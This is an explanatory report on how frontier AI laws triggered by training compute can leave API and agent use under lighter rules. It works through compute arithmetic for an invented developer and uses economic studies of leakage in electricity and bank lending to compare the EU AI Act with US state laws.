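# Regulatory arbitrage when AI rules cover training runs but not APIs and agents

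## What frontier AI rules attach to, and what lies outside them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and they can write software, answer scientific questions and do office work. Governments began writing rules for them in 2023. Most of these rules cover a model based on the amount of computation used to train it, and they place duties mainly on its developer. But much is done with a model after training, often by others. Customers use it over the internet, software companies build products around it, and those products can use large amounts of computation on a single job. When a rule burdens one way of doing something but not another way of doing much the same thing, people have a reason to choose the less burdened way. Lawyers use the term regulatory arbitrage for lawfully arranging an activity so that it falls under lighter rules while its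 economic substance stays the same.

### From the training run to the end user

Harrow, an invented AI developer, rents several thousand chips from a cloud provider and trains a model, Harrow-1, on a very large body of text. A model is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them until the model predicts its training text well. The largest stage of training is called pre-training. Harrow then trains the model further on smaller, chosen sets of examples, which is called fine-tuning, and tests it.

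At this point a regulator could impose requirements on Harrow or on the cloud provider, which knows who rents its chips and for how long. The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts how the US government tried both in an executive order of October 2023. The order required developers to report on very large training runs and cloud companies to verify who their foreign customers were, a process called know-your-customer checks. President Trump later revoked the order.

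Harrow's engineers start using Harrow-1 before anyone outside the company has access to it. This stage is called internal deployment.

Harrow then releases the model. It could publish the weights, which would let anyone with enough hardware run the model where Harrow can't monitor it. Instead, it sells access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on Harrow's servers. EU law treats this as a release too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list API access among the ways of placing a model on the market under the AI Act, the EU's general AI law of 2024. Each request triggers inference, which means running the trained model to produce an output. Harrow can now check its customers' identities and log their traffic, so a rule could require it to do either.

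One customer is Tidewell, a small software firm that sells a bookkeeping product. Tidewell is a downstream developer, a company that builds on a model somebody else trained. Its product is an agent, in which Harrow-1 chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools, such as reading email, matching invoices and preparing payments. Tidewell wrote the scaffold, the surrounding software that gives the model its tools, its memory and its repeated turns. Harrow determined the model's capabilities, but Tidewell decides what the model may access and how many steps it takes before a person checks its work. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) counts the weights and source code as the model and everything beyond them as the system, while conceding that the field has no agreed boundary. Under that definition the scaffold is part of the system, so a rule about systems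 would apply to Tidewell.

Finally, a dental practice subscribes, and its office manager tells the agent to deal with the month's bills. She is the end user, and she may not know whose model the agent runs on. If the agent pays a fraudulent invoice, the fault could lie in the model, the scaffold, the permissions the practice granted or the instruction she typed. Lawmakers could also put duties on the practice, since it chose to use the agent.

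### Counting the computation

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single multiplication or addition, say. For large language models of the usual design (the transformer), a rule of thumb gives the total:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. The factor of six comes from two passes through the model. In the forward pass, the model takes in a token and predicts what follows, using each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass calculates how to correct the parameters. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains that this takes about twice as many operations because the computer has to calculate corrections with respect to both the weights and the inputs of each layer. That adds about 4 FLOP, for a total of about 6 FLOP per parameter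 for each token. The figure goes back at least to Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and the Commission also uses it.

Suppose Harrow trains Harrow-1, a model with 200 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. The training compute is 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That makes Harrow-1 a covered model under the AI Act, whose stricter tier starts above 10²⁵ FLOP. It would have been well below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the revoked American order.

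Someone who knows only the hardware can calculate the same total by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. In its worked example, the Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation for Nvidia's H100 chip. At those values, Harrow would need 10,000 chips for about six weeks.

Using the finished model takes only the forward pass:

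**inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed**

Harrow-1 therefore uses about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. A short exchange of 1,000 tokens takes 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, roughly one part in 45 billion of the training run. If Tidewell's agent works through two million tokens of invoices and email, it uses 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, two thousand times as much as the short exchange but still a tiny fraction of training. By the same formulas, total inference compute overtakes training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, or 45 trillion tokens for Harrow-1. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, total inference compute for widely used systems can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

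Both formulas leave out most of the computation for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. This computation grows with the length of the text the model is processing. Kaplan and colleagues left it out because it is small when the text is much shorter than twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). If Harrow-1 has a width of 16,000, twelve times the width is about 190,000 tokens. An agent processing a year of invoices at once could well reach that length, where the actual computation per token is roughly double what the formula gives.

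A developer also has to know which operations to count. The preamble of the AI Act includes computation used to enhance the model before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and producing artificial training data. The Commission wants private artificial data counted in full, including samples the developer discarded, but lets developers leave out computation used for testing. It accepts estimates within 30%. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because downstream developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and re-measuring the total each time would be impractical. Under either method, the total excludes the computation used to process Tidewell's requests.

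### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A regulator who wants to know about a powerful model before its release has few facts to go on, because most of what matters about a model is unknown until it exists. Training compute is an exception, because companies reserve chips and money months ahead and so know roughly how large a run will be before they start it. The Commission therefore expects developers to estimate total training compute before pre-training begins and, if the estimate crosses the threshold, to notify the Commission within two weeks, while training is still unfinished.

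Training compute is easy to calculate, and Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud provider could confirm it without seeing how the developer designed the model. It also rises closely with cost. A run large enough to matter costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

A compute threshold helps only if training compute is related to risk. The argument for this link rests on scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction error falls predictably as developers increase parameters, data and compute together. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites this jump as a reason to examine the largest models closely, since their abilities may surprise even their developers.

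Other measures are closer to what lawmakers care about. These include tests of dangerous capabilities and the number of users, which gives some indication of how far a failure would spread. But nobody can test a model before it exists or count its users before release. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should be used as a first filter to identify models worth examining, and that closer examination should then determine which safeguards a developer needs. They and the Commission both call compute an imperfect proxy, and critics think it is becoming a worse one.

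### The trigger and the duties

This kind of filter separates a rule's trigger from its duties, which people often confuse. The trigger is the fact that brings a model or company under the rule, and the duties are what the company must then do. In the AI Act, the trigger for the stricter tier is usually training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP, though the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. The duties are to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the large-scale risks it poses, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

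A law whose duties are triggered by training can also regulate what happens afterwards. Those duties continue after training, and most would make little sense otherwise. The Commission considers a model's life to start with the large pre-training run and continue through its sale and use, and it expects Harrow to assess risks throughout. If Tidewell's agent caused a serious incident, Harrow could have to report it to the Commission, years after the training run that triggered the duty.

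The distinction also shows where the gaps are. One is in the trigger. If Harrow starts selling a version of Harrow-1 that generates ten times as much intermediate reasoning before it answers, the customer may get a better result, but the training total stays the same, so a model that was below the threshold remains below it. The other gap is in who the duties bind. Tidewell's agent runs on a model that is already covered, but the duties attached to that model fall on Harrow as the provider.

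Tidewell could itself become a provider if it modified the model heavily enough. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* by the law firm Slaughter and May. For Harrow-1, that threshold is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning the whole model on a billion tokens of bookkeeping records would take 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, one five-thousandth of the threshold.

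Tidewell is still subject to other laws. The AI Act has separate obligations for some companies that build systems on other people's models, and contract, liability and data-protection law apply to bookkeeping agents as they do to other software. Heim and Koessler themselves argue that in a complete body of AI law, most requirements should not depend on training compute.

### Arbitrage, evasion and ordinary change

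A rule can have a gap that no one uses, and using a gap may not count as arbitrage. Tax and financial lawyers have spent more time on these issues than AI specialists have.

Victor Fleischer (2010), in *Regulatory Arbitrage*, set out a general theory of regulatory arbitrage from the standpoint of tax law. In the definition that Pollman (2019) quotes in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, parties exploit "a gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its regulatory treatment". Fleischer's example is a company that would be better governed if it incorporated in Delaware but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax. The business is the same either way, and the plan is rational as long as the saving exceeds the added cost. Partnoy (2019) argues in *The Law of Two Prices* that traders who exploit an ordinary price difference tend to close it, whereas a difference created by regulation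 lasts until someone changes the regulation.

The Bermuda example depends on two jurisdictions having different laws. Pollman also describes categorical arbitrage, in which a company reaches the same practical result through an activity that the law puts in another category. This can happen within a single jurisdiction. She mentions Uber, which structured its business so that its drivers did not count as employees. The openings in frontier AI law are largely categorical, because they depend on whether computation counts as training or use and whether a company counts as a model's provider or a customer.

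A response to a rule counts as arbitrage only if the substance of the activity stays the same. Fleischer (2012), in *Tax and the Boundaries of the Firm*, imagines that without taxes Apple would buy assembled phones from a manufacturer in China. Taxes might lead it to set up its own manufacturing subsidiary there, which would change how the phones get made. Or it could set up a subsidiary in Singapore that buys from the outside manufacturer and resells to the rest of Apple at a higher price. Only the Singapore plan is arbitrage, because it shifts some of the profit to Singapore while the same people go on assembling the same phones.

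Harrow faces a similar choice. If it trains a smaller and less capable model because of the threshold, the rule has changed the substance of what Harrow does, possibly as lawmakers hoped. Under the Singapore plan, Harrow would instead keep the capability and move the computation to a place where the rule does not count it.

Evasion, by contrast, breaks the rule. Harrow would be evading the AI Act if it trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reported half, or reported nothing, and the Commission can fine a provider that fails to notify. The line between arbitrage and evasion is not always clear, and legal scholars call conduct that could fall on either side "avoision". Partnoy objects to describing regulatory arbitrage as "perfectly legal". He wants scholars to ask, among other things, whether the people who chose a structure reasonably believed it should receive the lighter treatment. That may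 be hard to answer under the AI Act for some time, because the Commission's guidelines do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Much of the movement below compute thresholds is not a response to the rules. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a competitor could match Harrow-1 nine months later with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold, without considering the threshold. Heim and Koessler regard such gains as gradual technical progress, not circumvention. A regulator might still want to lower the threshold in response.

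A company's move is arbitrage only if the company would not have made it without the rule. Developers were selling access through APIs before any government had set a compute threshold, and customers build agents because agents are useful to them, so growth in either is not enough to show arbitrage. Stronger evidence would be a practice that changed when a rule took effect, and only among the companies it covers. Training runs that bunch just below a threshold would also be evidence, as would an internal memo that gives the rule as the reason. Motives will often be mixed. If a company already had commercial reasons to spend more on inference and the threshold added another, the move is arbitrage only to the extent that the threshold made the difference. Reading a statute is enough to establish that it leaves a gap, and some arithmetic may show who would profit from using it. Showing that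 a company used the gap because of the rule requires evidence of what the company did and what it would otherwise have done.

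## How activity moves when only part of a market is regulated

Environmental and banking regulators have often written rules that cover only some of the firms in a market, and economists have studied where the business goes. *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* (Fowlie, working paper 2008, journal version 2009) models an industry in which some polluting firms must pay for their emissions while their rivals are exempt. The same mechanism applies wherever a rule raises costs for some sellers and not for others.

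When a partial rule causes exempt firms to produce and emit more, Fowlie calls the increase leakage and measures it in tons. Dividing those tons by the reduction at the covered firms gives the share of that reduction offset by leakage, which is easier to compare across industries.

### A market with two firms

The model has a fixed number of firms selling an identical product, such as electricity. Each firm chooses how much to produce, knowing that more output pushes the market price down and taking its rivals' output as given. Economists call this Cournot competition, and it suits markets where each seller is large enough to affect the price. The price falls in a straight line as output rises:

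**price = a − b × total output**

Here *a* is the price at which nobody would buy anything, and *b* is how far the price drops with each extra unit. Each firm's cost and pollution per unit are constant. Covered firms must also buy a permit for each ton they emit, which raises their cost per unit.

The rule doesn't change an exempt firm's costs and affects it only through the price. When covered firms cut output, the price rises and the exempt firm earns more on each unit it sells. It increases its output until another unit would lower the price too much to be worth making.

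Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and there are two firms, A and B, each with a unit cost of 20. A earns the most by producing (100 − 20 − B's output) ÷ 2 units, and B earns the most by producing (100 − 20 − A's output) ÷ 2. Both formulas hold only when each firm produces about 26.7 units.

Now a rule adds 12 to A's unit cost. A's formula becomes (68 − B's output) ÷ 2, and B's stays the same. A makes 18.7 units and B makes 30.7.

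| | No rule | Rule covers A only | Rule covers both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's output | 26.7 | 18.7 | 22.7 |
| B's output | 26.7 | 30.7 | 22.7 |
| Total output | 53.3 | 49.3 | 45.3 |
| Price | 46.7 | 50.7 | 54.7 |
| A's profit | 711 | 348 | 514 |
| B's profit | 711 | 940 | 514 |

A has cut 8 units and B has added 4, so half of A's reduction leaks to B. The partial rule still lowers total output, but only half as much as a rule on both firms would. Fowlie proves that this order holds generally in her model, with output highest under no rule and lowest under a full one. The rule also costs A about half its profit and raises B's by about a third, so B has a good reason to stay exempt and to oppose any extension of the rule.

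### Why competition and easy switching increase leakage

With any number of firms, Fowlie finds that

**leakage = (covered firms × exempt firms × permit price × E₁ × E₀) ÷ ((all firms + 1) × b)**

where E₁ and E₀ are the average emissions per unit at covered and exempt firms. In the two-firm case, with one ton per unit and a permit price of 12, this gives 12 ÷ 3 = 4, as in the table.

Leakage grows as the industry becomes more competitive. A large firm holds back from expanding because doing so lowers the price of everything it already sells. A small exempt firm has fewer sales to protect, so it goes after the business its covered rivals have given up. If all firms pollute equally per unit, Fowlie's equations imply that the share of the reduction that leaks is the number of exempt firms divided by that number plus one, however many firms are covered. Half the reduction leaks with one exempt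 firm, three-quarters with three, and 90% with nine.

Buyers' sensitivity to price doesn't affect the share that leaks. If demand responds strongly to price (a small *b*), more tons leak, but the covered firms' cuts grow in proportion.

The model assumes that buyers can switch easily. The firms' products are identical, so buyers don't care whose they get, and Fowlie does not vary this. A small change to the two-firm example shows how much leakage depends on this assumption. Suppose buyers see the two products as different, so that B's output affects A's price only half as strongly as A's own output does, and vice versa. Each firm then starts at 32 units. The same cost of 12 cuts A's output by 6.4 and raises B's by 1.6, so a quarter of A's reduction leaks to B instead of half, and none would leak if the two products didn't compete at all.

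Fowlie also considers firms that sell part of their output in advance, as power companies often do. A firm that has already sold some output at an agreed price loses less if the market price later falls, so it produces more. That makes the market more competitive and increases leakage. With advance sales, A and B each start at 32 units. The rule lowers A's output to 17.6 and raises B's to 41.6, so two-thirds of A's reduction leaks to B.

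These results assume that every firm keeps producing. In a perfectly competitive market with constant costs and no capacity limits, the cheapest firm supplies everyone, so leakage is all or nothing. If the covered firm's unit cost is 20 and its exempt rival's is 25, a compliance cost of 4 per unit moves no business, while one of 6 moves all of it. Fowlie therefore calls the link between competition and leakage ambiguous once firms can drop out.

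### When a partial rule makes things worse

The example so far assumes that both firms do equal harm per unit. Suppose instead that each of A's units does 1 unit of harm and each of B's does 3. The rule then raises total harm from 106.7 to 110.7, because A's cut of 8 units removes 8 units of harm while B's 4 extra units add 12. With one covered firm and one exempt firm, total harm rises whenever the exempt firm's output is more than twice as harmful per unit as the covered firm's. With nine exempt rivals, all equally harmful per unit, total harm rises once their output is more than about 11% more harmful than A's, because they replace 90% of the output A gives up.

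Fowlie fixes emissions per unit because a power plant can do little about its carbon dioxide in the short run, apart from running less. Many other rules aim to make each unit safer. If the 12 that A spends on compliance halves the harm of each unit it makes, total harm in the original example falls from 53.3 to 40, even though business still moves to B. That move has no net effect on harm, because B gains only half a unit for each unit A loses, and B's units are now twice as harmful as A's. If compliance removed three-quarters of the harm from each of A's units, total harm would be 35.3, compared with 33.3 if no business had moved. The safer a rule makes the covered product, the more harm results from each sale lost to B.

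### When a partial rule beats a full one

It seems obvious that covering everyone is better than covering some, but Fowlie shows that it can be worse.

One reason is that the covered firms may be the ones that do more harm per unit. If the harm in the example is reversed, so that each unit from A does 3 and each unit from B does 1, total harm is 106.7 with no rule, 86.7 if the rule covers only A, and 90.7 if it covers both. Extending the rule to B raises the cost of the less harmful product and sends some customers back to A.

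The other reason is that firms with market power already hold output down to keep prices up, so buyers get too little even before any rule. A pollution charge cuts output further, and a full charge cuts it more than a partial one. A partial rule may also move production to a firm with lower production costs. Fowlie illustrates this with a market in which price is 80 minus total output, the covered firm's unit cost is 3, the exempt firm's is 1, and each ton of pollution does 10 in damage. If both firms emit one ton per unit, the net benefit to society (the value to buyers, less production costs and damage) is 2,186 with no rule, 2,137 with a partial rule and 2,057 with a full one.

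In that example, having no rule is best because the damage from pollution is small compared with the loss from restricted output. Fowlie notes that as damage per ton rises, a partial rule is best in a narrower range of cases, and that once the damage is high enough, full regulation is always better than none. So the argument for exempting some firms is weakest where the possible harm is very large, and very large harms are the main reason lawmakers write separate rules for frontier AI.

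### California's electricity

California passed a law in 2006 to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels by 2020. It buys much of its electricity from neighbouring states, but it cannot legally regulate the power plants there. Fowlie simulated a carbon price of $25 a ton on electricity, applied either to every producer in California and six neighbouring western states or only to producers in California.

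Her simulation is much more detailed than the two-firm model. It uses data on the costs and emissions of individual generating units to calculate which units would have supplied power in each hour of 2004. It also includes limits on plant capacity and on the main transmission lines into the state. In one version, the eleven largest owners choose output strategically, as in the Cournot model, while smaller owners accept the market price. In another, no owner has market power.

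| | Large firms act strategically | Perfect competition |
|---|---|---|
| CO₂ reduction, all producers covered | 19.7 million tons | 26.4 million tons |
| CO₂ reduction, only California covered | 7.0 million tons | 6.7 million tons |
| Share of the full reduction achieved | 35% | 25% |
| Cost per ton, all producers covered | $31 | under $6 |
| Cost per ton, only California covered | $78 | $80 |

In the strategic version, the partial rule cuts emissions from plants inside California by about 20 million tons. Emissions across the region fall by only 7 million tons because emissions in other states rise by about 13 million, offsetting about 65% of California's reduction.

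The percentage drops from 35% to 25% mainly because full coverage would achieve more in a competitive market. The partial rule achieves about 7 million tons either way, and the leaked share under perfect competition is 63%, almost the same as before. Fowlie's figures therefore don't quite support the claim that competition increases leakage. Perhaps other features of the simulation, such as capacity limits and fixed demand, outweigh the effect found in the simpler model.

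In the short run, the power industry cuts emissions by running cleaner plants more and dirtier plants less. In the strategic version, full coverage raises emissions from California's own plants slightly, from 52 million tons to 54 million, because they take over work from dirtier plants elsewhere. The partial rule cuts the same plants' emissions to 32 million tons and moves production toward plants that are dirtier and cost more to run. In theory, partial regulation could have made production more efficient, but in this market it made production less efficient.

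The simulation comes reasonably close to actual 2004 prices, though it overstates emissions across the region by about 12%. It forecasts how firms would respond to a scheme that did not yet exist. California was also working on a way to reduce the leakage by charging whoever first delivered power into the state for the emissions from generating it, wherever the plant was. Fowlie notes that this would amount to full coverage if officials could trace every import to its source, but she doubts they could.

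### US guidance on risky loans

Bank lending offers evidence of what firms did after a partial rule took effect. In March 2013 three US agencies, including the Federal Reserve, issued guidance to restrain leveraged lending, or loans to companies that lenders consider risky. The market had grown quickly, and the agencies thought lending standards were slipping. The guidance covered how the institutions they supervised should assess borrowers, value businesses and manage bad loans. Nonbanks, such as private equity firms, made the same kind of loan, but these agencies did not supervise them.

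Kim, Plosser and Santos studied the effects of the supervisory guidance on leveraged lending in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (2018). *Did the Supervisory Guidance on Leveraged Lending Work?*, their 2016 post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, describes the data. They used records of syndicated loans, which several lenders make together, and counted a loan as leveraged if its interest rate was at least 2.5 percentage points above LIBOR, then a standard benchmark rate. They compared lenders by type and singled out the banks that the Federal Reserve supervises most closely because of their importance to the financial system.

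Liberty Street Economics showed that the most closely supervised banks cut their leveraged lending the most, while nonbanks increased theirs. This difference helps separate the effect of the guidance from a change in demand. If companies had simply wanted fewer risky loans, lending would probably have fallen at nonbanks too.

According to Kim and colleagues, the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after supervisors clarified it. The original text let banks keep their own definitions of a leveraged loan. In November 2014 the agencies stated that the guidance also applied to the nonbank subsidiaries of banking groups, to loans that banks bought from others, and to loans that they made in order to pass on to other lenders. This closed several ways a bank might have kept the business while avoiding the guidance.

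The three economists conclude that the guidance caused leveraged lending to move to nonbanks. But the nonbanks probably did not replace all the lending that banks had dropped, since leveraged lending declined as a share of all corporate lending after early 2013.

This comes close to the evidence that would show a response to an AI rule. The covered firms changed their behaviour, the uncovered firms moved the other way, and the timing fits when the rule became clear. This pattern does not necessarily show arbitrage by any one company. A bank that stopped making a loan was doing what its supervisors wanted, and a nonbank that took on the customer was competing for business.

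The banks did not leave the market entirely, though. Kim and colleagues found that nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their own leveraged lending, although the economists did not trace the money from loan to loan. The study's title calls this a "revolving door of risk". A bank that no longer lends to a heavily indebted retailer can lend to an investment firm, which then lends to the retailer. If enough of the investment firm's borrowers default, the firm may be unable to repay the bank.

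They also found no sign that nonbanks used laxer lending policies than banks. In Fowlie's terms, the output that moved was not clearly dirtier than the output it replaced. Total risk may therefore have fallen along with total lending, but according to the blog post, risk did not necessarily fall as much as the banks' lending did.

### Tighter bank rules in 22 countries

In the International Monetary Fund working paper *From Banks to Nonbanks*, Albuquerque, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern more widely, using syndicated loans from 5,904 lenders in 22 countries between 2000 and 2019. Almost half of those lenders were nonbanks. The rules studied were meant to protect the banking system as a whole and included limits on credit growth, requirements to set money aside for bad loans, and stress tests.

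Regulators tend to tighten such rules when credit is booming, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. The economists therefore estimated how strict each country's rules would have been given its economic conditions, and studied only the differences from that estimate. They also compared loans from banks and nonbanks to the same company in the same quarter, so that changes in the company's demand for credit would affect both. Their index records whether a country tightened or loosened a rule but not by how much, so the size of the effects is less certain than their direction.

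After a tightening of typical size, bank lending fell by 1.9%. Nonbank lending rose by 1.6% relative to bank lending, so it hardly changed in absolute terms. Nonbanks gained market share because banks lent less. Leakage, as defined so far, requires the uncovered activity to grow, so there was almost none.

A rise in market share is easy to confuse with leakage. If A's output in the two-firm example fell from 26.7 to 18.7 while B's stayed the same, B's share of the market would rise from 50% to 59% without any leakage. Similarly, if uncovered AI services gained market share after a law took effect, that alone would not show that they had taken over the covered companies' business.

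Nonbanks can expand when banks lend less. Albuquerque and colleagues found that a surprise tightening of monetary policy raised nonbank lending by 2.5% in absolute terms. They attribute this to depositors taking money out of banks when interest rates rise. Some of that money ends up with nonbanks, which can then lend it. Tighter bank rules had no comparable effect on nonbank lending in their data. To take over business, an exempt firm needs both a cost advantage and the money, equipment or other inputs to serve additional customers.

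The study also found weak evidence that banks lend more to their exempt rivals when regulation tightens. After a tightening, banks shifted their lending towards nonbanks by roughly 0.8 to 1.5% relative to their lending to ordinary companies, though not every version of the estimate was statistically significant. This is possibly because capital rules often treat a loan to a nonbank as safer than a loan to an ordinary company, so the bank needs less capital to support it. If so, the rules would make it cheaper for a bank to fund an exempt rival than to compete with it. The economists say their method cannot establish the mechanism.

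The shift was larger in loans that involved banks with little capital, which the rules constrained most. After a tightening, the nonbanks' share rose by 1.7 percentage points more in these loans than in others, where it rose by about 3 points. The study found no such difference when it sorted banks by their bad loans instead. Nonbanks generally lend more to risky companies than banks do, but the study found no sign that tighter rules moved risky borrowers to them disproportionately.

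### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI

None of these studies examined AI companies, so they apply to AI only by analogy. Some of the conditions that produced leakage in electricity and lending seem to be present in the AI market, and others are missing or take a different form.

A company that uses a model through an API can usually switch providers by changing a small amount of code, though it has to test its product again, and contracts or data arrangements may tie it to the old provider. The bigger obstacle is finding another model that is good enough. Tidewell, the invented bookkeeping firm, may have a dozen models to choose from if it only needs to read invoices. For untangling the accounts of a bankrupt multinational, it may have two or three, and perhaps all of them are covered by the rules. The invoice case resembles Fowlie's identical product, while the multinational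 case is closer to the example in which buyers see the products as different and less activity leaks.

The revolving door has a close counterpart in AI, since a covered developer can supply the model on which an uncovered company builds its product. Suppose a rule made it expensive for Harrow, the invented developer, to offer its own agents. Harrow could sell more API access to firms like Tidewell, which would offer the agents instead. Harrow's revenue would come from a different customer, but its servers would run much the same computation. Like the banks that lent to nonbanks, Harrow would profit from the uncovered business and so have little reason to discourage it.

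The effect also depends on whether the cost is per unit or fixed. In Fowlie's model, the covered firm sells less because the rule raises the cost of every unit. A safety evaluation or a published report costs about the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million. If the rule in the two-firm example cost A a fixed 100 instead of 12 per unit, both firms would still produce 26.7 units and nothing would leak. A fixed cost does give a company a reason to avoid triggering the rule, for instance by keeping a training run just under the threshold, if doing so costs less than complying. Customer checks, traffic monitoring and human review come closer to per-unit costs, and so do refusals. If a safeguard makes a model less useful to some customers, they will pay less for it. In the two-firm example, a drop of 12 in what buyers will pay for A's product has the same effect on output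 as a rise of 12 in its cost.

Fewer companies can train frontier AI models than compete in the markets these studies cover. If a threshold covers all of them, there is no exempt rival of the same quality, and the leaked share in Fowlie's equations is zero. That protection may not last, because better algorithms let more companies reach a given level of ability with less training compute, and any that do so below the threshold become exempt rivals. It also applies only to models. Writing a scaffold costs far less than training a frontier model, so many more firms can sell agents, and new ones can enter quickly. Fowlie's model doesn't account for this entry because it keeps the number of firms fixed.

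Limited chip capacity could slow this movement. Running a large model for many users takes many chips, and an uncovered provider that can't get enough of them can't take on a covered rival's customers, even if its prices are attractive. But this wouldn't limit Tidewell, which uses Harrow's chips.

The largest difference is in what the supplier can see and do. A bank that has lent money to a nonbank generally has to wait for repayment, and it may know little about the companies the money reaches. Harrow processes every request from Tidewell's agent, so it can log the requests, limit them or close the account the same day. Regulators can therefore use a rule on one link in the supply chain to affect the next, which they couldn't do in Fowlie's power market. They lose this option if Harrow publishes the weights and Tidewell runs the model on its own hardware. Even with an API, Harrow may not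 be able to tell from the requests what Tidewell's product is for.

Finally, harm from AI may be spread much less evenly than pollution from electricity, where one megawatt-hour from a given plant pollutes about as much as the next. Most people who use an AI model do nothing dangerous with it, and safeguards barely affect them. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack has much more reason to look for a provider without safeguards. Suppose that 10 of Harrow's 1,000 customers account for half the harm its model could do. If those 10 moved to an uncovered provider that served them without safeguards, Harrow would lose only 1% of its customers, but half of the potential harm would fall outside the rule. The lending studies don't settle whether this would happen. Nonbanks gained most where banks were under the greatest pressure, yet risky borrowers did not move to them disproportionately. For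 AI, knowing which customers leave and what they do afterwards would be more useful than knowing how much business moves in total.

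## What current frontier AI laws require before and after release

Training compute largely determines which models and companies frontier AI laws cover, but most of the duties apply when the developer releases the model or later. They include reports on risks, reports on serious incidents and, in Illinois, yearly audits. The common criticism that these laws regulate training and ignore use is therefore only partly right. The main gap is that the laws place few duties on other companies that put the model to use, since almost all of the duties fall on the company that trained it.

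Four laws set special rules for the most capable models: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. The American laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold taken from Executive Order 14110, which was issued in October 2023 and has since been revoked. Maldonado writes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, that no model on the market had crossed the threshold when the order was issued. xAI's Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for the threshold and cites an Epoch AI projection that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

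Harrow-1, the invented model trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, falls under the EU's stricter rules but none of the state laws. Suppose Harrow then trains Harrow-2, a model with 600 billion parameters, on 50 trillion tokens. That takes 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so all four laws cover it.

### What counts as a release

The California, New York and Illinois laws all define deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This wording appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws that reproduces the California text; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which contains the amended New York law; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed text of SB 315 from before the governor signed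 it.

None of these texts mentions APIs, but API access clearly fits the definition. Tidewell, the invented bookkeeping firm, is a third party that uses Harrow-2 through the API, and its agent combines the model with other software. A limited release to a few chosen customers would also count, since the definition requires only one third party. API access also counts as a release in the EU.

Giving someone access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, and Illinois also exempts access given mainly for research. Harrow can therefore let outside testers try Harrow-2 before publishing anything. Use by Harrow's own staff isn't deployment either, though the state laws require some reporting on it.

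Use by a sister company is harder to classify. All three laws define an affiliate as a company under common control with another, but they use the term in counting revenue and do not define "third party". If Harrow gave Harrow-2 to an affiliate that used it to build agents, a court might have to decide whether Harrow had deployed the model. Selling those agents to the public would probably count as deployment, because the buyers are third parties.

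By the same definition, Tidewell arguably deploys Harrow-2 when it sells its agent to the dental practice. This creates no duties for Tidewell, because the state laws place those duties on a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model.

### The European duties

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can try to rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Under Article 51(3), the Commission can change the threshold to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. Maldonado points out that California's law requires only a yearly reassessment of its definitions, so the legislature would still have to act to change them.

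Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. As part of the evaluation, the developer must try to make the model misbehave, and it must secure the hardware as well as the model. The article covers risks from developing, selling or using the model, so Harrow has to consider what customers like Tidewell might do with Harrow-2. The EU's code of practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show compliance, concentrates on four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

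A separate article requires Harrow to give companies that build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits. This helps Tidewell comply with whatever other rules apply to it, but Tidewell would come under Article 55 only if it heavily modified the model.

The Commission enforces these duties. It can fine a model's provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The duties began in August 2025, and the power to fine began a year later.

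### The state duties up to release

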